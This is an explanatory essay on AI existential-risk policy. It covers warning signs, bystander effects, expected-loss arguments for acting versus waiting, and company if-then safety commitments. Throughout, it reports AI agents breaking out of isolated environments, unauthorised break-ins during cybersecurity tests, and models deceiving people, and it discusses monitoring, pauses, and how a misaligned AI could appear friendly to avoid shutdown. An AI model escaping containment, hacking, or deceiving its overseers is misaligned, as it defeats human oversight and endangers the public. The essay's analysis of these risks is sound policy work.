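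OpenAI made expensive changes to its conduct after failures that, as far as anyone has reported, killed nobody. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the July attack had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

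But the August repairs did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end, and Anthropic said after the first pause that it did not need to slow down. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of training. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration, and OpenAI resumed training three days later.

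How much people can achieve by fixing one failure after another depends on how many rounds they have time for. About two months passed between OpenAI's discovery of the July attack and the September escape. If AIs stay dangerous but beatable for two years, there is time for about twelve rounds of that length. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it already has at Anthropic, AIs will pass through the same range of abilities in one year, which leaves time for six. At ten times the original speed, there would be time for only one. AI might also speed up the repairs, but people would then have to trust it to make them. The repairs in this case only closed gaps in a network, and nobody knows how long it would take to correct an AI's aims.

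### Whether anyone notices

People can also miss a warning that has already arrived. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents only after it disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

Anthropic had a similar experience with the four break-ins mentioned in the previous section. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and reported them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a group of transcripts that the search had missed. One recorded a break-in in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence had been in the company's records for seven months.

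Tests can miss new kinds of failure too. In July OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in ways none of the company's earlier tests had caught, partly because a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI cut off access and used the failures to design new tests. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this as learning from experience, but the new tests came after the failures, which would be too late for a system that could win a conflict with humanity.

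A company can try to avoid arguments about what counts as a warning by defining a threshold beforehand. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic gave METR extensive inside access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. So even with a threshold set in advance, people may disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and outsiders may be unable to check.

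METR also examined whether misalignment in Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review but redacted nothing.

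A model that is safe mainly because it is weak is on the "before" side of Yudkowsky and Soares's gap. A year without a catastrophe is then almost equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned, and weakness stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. None of this is evidence that the models are misaligned. But it does suggest that a model becoming capable enough to be dangerous, before anyone can give a better reason to trust it than its weakness, would be a warning sign people could look for without waiting for a disaster.

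### Chances to stop

Some critics think that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI even if they miss the early signs. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one." In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assemble the critics' argument from several writers and call it "checkpoints for intervention." They use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of extinction.

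Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that even a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and would therefore want to preserve us. In their view, only a fully automated economy could end that dependence, and people could reconsider at many points before creating one. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mostly because people might misuse it.

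Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence once it existed. It could make money in financial markets, impersonate people, hack into military networks and keep backup copies of itself in many places. They think it is more promising to stop before anyone builds one. But people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and competitors would have to agree not to build it either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and no leading laboratory joined.

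Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. If an AI is far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it will get past most obstacles that people can think of. A real superintelligence might still need years to build factories that could run without human workers. During those years it would depend on us, as Richards and his co-authors say. But that dependence would give a misaligned AI a reason to seem friendly, so people might see no need to switch it off while they still could.

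It may also be hard to tell when a checkpoint has been reached. Nobody is likely to announce that the economy has become fully automated. Companies will hand tasks to AI one at a time, because it does each one better or more cheaply, and perhaps no single decision will look like the one that gives up control.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 weaken the pessimistic lesson that Swoboda and colleagues draw from the failed letter, since a leading company did stop some of its most advanced training. But the pauses fell short of the letter's request that companies stop together for six months before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped alone, for two weeks at most, after its own agents had broken out.

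### Smoke under the door

People may see a sign of danger and do nothing because nobody else seems worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

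Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) applies this to AI. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. People leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would do the same for AI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable".

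One of his reasons is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

People can also reinterpret a sign after it appears. Some had expected a computer to master the board game Go only when human-level AI was close. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best players, people could say that Go was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky recalls asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

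A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. However many rolls have gone by, the expected wait is another twenty, even just before the one appears. If AI were like this, people could never see the danger approaching. But AI researchers can measure how much more their systems do each year, so they should be able to anticipate the danger somewhat better than someone rolling a die can anticipate a one.

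Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, agrees that people hide their fear in company but doubts that alarms stop them from doing so. In a later version of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger more gradually, as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument on LessWrong, lists climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering, COVID and nuclear weapons as dangers that led to much caution without any single moment when worry became acceptable.

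Events since then have gone more as Grace expected. Some senior staff at AI companies now warn openly of human extinction. American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Representative Ted Lieu's office. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end. He could therefore accept these events as signs and conclude that the end is near, but nobody can check that conclusion unless he says how near.

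He was right that people would keep arguing about the signs. CPO Magazine said that so many companies had disclosed escapes that it "almost seemed like a marketing campaign", but added that independent tests had confirmed the behaviour.

Concern that builds gradually may also come too late. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about the ozone layer, which was soon enough because the ozone thinned slowly. But some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Grace herself wrote that the usual process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge", though she didn't think it hopeless.

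### Whether small failures help

If people learn mainly from failures, it might be better for AI to fail while it is weak. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this into an argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would only let her climb higher before she fell.

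They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI. Suppose that a failure, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen, that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Then the measures make things worse. They offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which assumption is wrong.

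The three philosophers doubt that safety measures can keep up indefinitely, though failure isn't certain. Fallible people have to write the rules and operate the off switch. The measures also have to work almost perfectly, whereas an AI can do great damage without being precise.

An early failure makes a later one less likely only if people respond to it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will eventually kill everyone. If a disaster that kills 10,000 people leads governments to halve that risk, the reduction saves about 400 million lives on average. If people explain the disaster away, the risk stays at 10 percent despite the deaths.

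Training a model until it stops saying alarming things may remove a warning without fixing its cause. Monitoring, by contrast, can prevent a disaster and still leave a record of what the model tried to do. OpenAI's response to the July attack is some evidence that a company can learn from a failure that kills nobody, though only a second escape showed that the first repairs were not enough.

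## Acting when proof may come too late

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI while people still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. To take precautions, they don't need proof that one will happen, or even a belief that it probably will. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### A small chance of a vast loss

People usually compare such choices by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent, gives about 30 million, and even a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000.

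Unless a catastrophe's probability is tiny, the case for acting against it depends mainly on how much would be lost. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If officials believed in even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives, they would have reason to spend vastly more on safety and to consider stopping AI development. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to take such steps based on numbers they regard as guesses.

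A policy's value depends on how much of the danger it removes. A treaty would save 80 million expected lives if it lowered the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 percent, but none if everyone ignored it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a single probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would reduce the risk. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected governments to deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but governments would still have to deflect it.

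We can calculate what an asteroid would do if nobody acted. It is harder to say what "nobody acted" would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster can still estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular law, though both estimates will be very uncertain. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy.

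### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a believer gives up. Narayanan and Kapoor find similar reasoning among people who count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction. If that loss is practically infinite, any chance of extinction, however small, makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

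Nick Bostrom showed where this leads with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer, finally claiming magical powers and promising Pascal an enormously long and happy life. However small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Pascal can escape only by lowering the probability as fast as the promise grows, or by refusing to let tiny probabilities decide the matter.

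Without some limit of this kind, expected loss would justify precautions against any catastrophe someone could imagine, including precautions that contradict each other. One person could demand an end to AI research because it will anger a god, and another could demand more research because only a superintelligence can appease that god.

Safety engineers also worry about small probabilities, but unlike the mugger, they can justify their concern. An engineer who thinks a reactor part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing can describe how it would break. Other engineers, who gain nothing if she is right, can test the same metal. She also worked out her figure from measurements, whereas the mugger only needs Pascal to accept a probability high enough to make the bargain seem worthwhile.

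Predictions of AI catastrophe include a mechanism, although people dispute every step of it. The independent support is mixed. Experiments have shown models acting against their developers' intentions, but many of the experts who expect worse have read the same few arguments. The probabilities are the weakest part, since nobody has derived them from measurements. Still, the AI experts whose median estimate was 3 percent were asked how likely extinction was, and didn't need a number that would justify a policy.

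Pascal's wager is a poor comparison for a risk of 3 percent. A patient who refuses an optional operation because it has a 3 percent chance of killing her is being sensible. The comparison fits much better when someone puts the risk at one in a billion and argues that the trillions of future people at stake make up for the low probability. If we count only people now alive, a one in a billion risk comes to about eight expected deaths, which would justify very little precaution.

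### What it costs to wait

Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 100, and that the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening if nobody takes the precaution. Acting now costs 1. Never acting costs 5 on average. People could also wait, and take the precaution only if they get a usable warning, meaning one that comes in time and that they act on. If a fraction q of catastrophes would give such a warning, waiting costs on average:

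0.05 × (q + 100(1 − q))

People who wait lose nothing in the 95 percent of cases without a catastrophe. In the other 5 percent, they lose 1 if they get a usable warning and 100 if they don't. If half of catastrophes would give a usable warning, the expected loss from waiting is about 2.5, compared with 1 from acting now. Waiting is better only when q, the share of catastrophes that would give a usable warning, is above 80/99, or about 81 percent. Bostrom's argument that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win implies that q is much lower, while Barnett and colleagues' expectation of fixable intermediate stages implies that it is high.

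The example assumes that the precaution always works, that there are no false alarms, and that we lose no benefits by slowing AI down. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 81% |
| The precaution works only half the time | 61% |
| It always works now, but only half the time after a warning | Never cheaper |
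| A fifth of the futures without a catastrophe produce a false alarm | 85% |
| The precaution also loses benefits worth 2 | 41% |
| The catastrophe has a 10% chance | 91% |
| The catastrophe has a 3% chance | 67% |
| The catastrophe has a 1% chance | 0% |

An unreliable precaution is worth less, which favours waiting, and one that works less than a fifth of the time isn't worth taking at all. But if the precaution works well now and poorly later, even a guaranteed warning doesn't justify waiting. False alarms also count against waiting, because people who wait will sometimes take the precaution when it isn't needed. Acting now is unnecessary 95 percent of the time, but the cost of 1 already accounts for that.

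Any benefits lost by taking the precaution strengthen the case for waiting. If they raised its total cost above 5, it would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. The choice also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. At 1 percent, acting now costs exactly as much as never acting, so any chance of a warning makes it better to wait. People who accept the superforecasters' estimate could therefore choose differently from people who accept the AI experts', even if they agreed about everything else in the example.

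People can also try to improve the warnings. If monitoring raised q from 50 to 90 percent, the cost of waiting would fall from about 2.5 to 0.55, which is 0.45 less than the cost of acting now. Monitoring that costs less than 0.45 is therefore worth buying, even for someone who would otherwise act today.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls the choice between acting and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if officials wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities might make it impossible to reduce the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. They don't recommend which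 risk to take.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind acknowledge that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive because they rest on less evidence. For severe harms, however, they reject waiting to observe a problem before fixing it. They put off addressing some risks until there is more evidence, because they expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps as long as developers increase computing power and other inputs steadily. Waiting is reasonable if q is high for those risks. But they also say that the overall pace may accelerate, which would leave less time to use the evidence.

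### Making evidence appear sooner

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) mainly argues that officials who demand proof before they regulate may make the proof harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about letting engineers describe a product's dangers in emails, because an opponent could later use the emails in court.

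Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can use a demand for evidence to cause delay, but not that the demand is wrong about AI. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, while nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction.

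Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a rule of the first kind, and requiring a nutrition label is a rule of the second. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require labels sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI.

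Companies might object that such reports will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but the burden of all 15 measures together is less obviously negligible, especially for a small company.

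Casper and his co-authors also criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which said that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They found its proposals vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made more specific proposals. It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, along with independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. The two groups now recommend much the same things.

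The California group also accepts evidence other than harm that has already happened. It points out that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. The example shows that theory can sometimes replace observation, but nobody has a theory of superintelligence as good as the theory of fission.

Bommasani and colleagues advise officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a would-be poisoner can learn only as much from a chatbot as from a search engine, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. The idea works well for misuse, but it does little to narrow the disagreement about losing control of AI, because existing technology can't take over the world, so all of that risk is marginal.

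### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. A sceptic loses little by supporting such a promise, since he expects that nobody will ever have to keep it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such company framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

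A commitment is useful only if it specifies the right trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 as "High" for hacking ability, which led to extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but triggered no protocol because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic did restrict access to the model, but its policy did not require this.

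Many thresholds are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative. The start-up Magic promised to halt development if its tests for dangerous abilities weren't ready in time. But if a model crossed a red line, Magic committed only to measures that include "delaying or pausing development in the worst case", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

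A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version allows more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in one company binding itself while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now judge for itself whether the benefits exceeded the risks. He preferred this to Anthropic quietly breaking the promise later.

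Broken promises matter in the waiting example because a warning is usable only if people act on it. If 90 percent of catastrophes would set off a trigger in time, and companies would honour 80 percent of the triggers, then q is 72 percent, which is too low to justify waiting.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what triggers for a pause people might have written in 2020. One would probably have been an AI that deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should already have paused. One could reply that people in 2020 expected this behaviour only from much more powerful systems, and that it is reasonable to revise a trigger after learning otherwise. But a commitment doesn't bind anyone if people can always revise its trigger once a model sets it off.

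A treaty could remove the excuse about competitors. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes that the most powerful countries agree now on which abilities would trigger controls, and then verify each other's compliance. A critic described this as racing to the brink and hoping they can stop. That is a weakness if dangerous abilities arrive quickly or a model can hide them. Countries could reduce it by setting the trigger well below the level they fear, but they would then have more false alarms.

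### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are worth having even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend several that they think both sides could accept. Governments could pay for research on AI risks, build early warning systems, hire more technical experts and help network defenders use AI. Like Casper and colleagues, they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

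"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements all but ruled out an impact. This is a good argument for research, but the astronomers had seven years and knew which measurements would settle the question, which may not be true of AI.

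A reader of their earlier essay agreed that policies should be useful if the risk is low, but asked whether they shouldn't also be useful if it is high. Suppose that, in the waiting example, harmless policies remove a tenth of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent then faces an expected loss of 0.09, and has no reason to accept a loss of 1 for a further precaution. Someone who puts it at 5 percent still faces an expected loss of 4.5, and has nearly as much reason to take the precaution as before. Both should support the harmless policies, but they will still disagree about restrictions.

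Some policies reduce one danger but worsen another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and run, so that no company or government has too much power. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously for now and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so this recommendation fits badly with their own principle that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong.

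### What a false alarm costs

Precautions against AI could delay things that people badly need, such as new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one in 100 of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about one in 13,000. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about one in 270. Many people who are worried about AI think that a year's delay would reduce the risk by much more than that if the time were used well, but they have to argue that it would be.

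False alarms also make people less willing to listen. Suppose 90 percent of catastrophes would give a usable warning, but people ignored half of all warnings after a false alarm. Then q would fall to 45 percent, and the average loss from waiting would rise from 0.55 to about 2.8. Someone who calls for precautions against a 5 percent risk should expect to look wrong 19 times out of 20. She can protect her credibility by saying beforehand that the catastrophe probably won't happen, though this makes it harder to persuade anyone to act.

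Kapoor and Narayanan's main concern about intervention is the growth of state power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they discuss attempts to restrict dangerous AI to a few actors. Countries that want nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent obstacle for AI, and say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A government serious about stopping such models from spreading would need to license them and restrict what researchers could publish. If it relied on these controls alone, a single technical breakthrough could defeat them.

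They also recall the American government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it feared would help criminals. The government limited exports, proposed that every system include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. After courts and officials removed most of the restrictions, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. The restrictions are a good example of a precaution that would have done far more harm than its supporters expected. But encryption did not threaten to kill everyone, so wrongly allowing it would have done much less harm than wrongly allowing an AI that did.

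### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes the public reasons it can examine. Supporters of restrictions can argue from a similar principle. If AI might kill everyone, then companies that build it are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, based on a controversial belief that AI will be safe. In many countries, the burden of proof falls on drug companies, which must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

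Each side therefore sees the other as the one interfering. The disagreement matters more than usual because neither side can prove its case. If developers had to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, nobody could build one, but nobody could stop them if critics had to prove that it would be fatal.

Comparing expected losses gives a more moderate standard. A precaution that would certainly work is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is greater than the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the catastrophe. In the waiting example, that threshold is 1 percent. Someone who insists on 95 percent certainty before acting implies that the precaution is almost as bad as the catastrophe. That view might be defensible if the precaution is a permanent world government with control over all computing, but not if it is incident reporting.

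S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). He thought political decisions should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, because a government should have very good evidence before it does something drastic and irreversible.

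Kapoor and Narayanan also think that the standard should depend on the measure. They would require stronger reasons for a restriction if the harm is only anticipated, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if a government imposes it by emergency powers instead of the normal process. They wrote mainly about misuse, where a law that restricts developers may punish them for what criminals do. In a catastrophe caused by misalignment, the developer would have built the system that did the harm, so one of their reasons for a higher standard would not apply.
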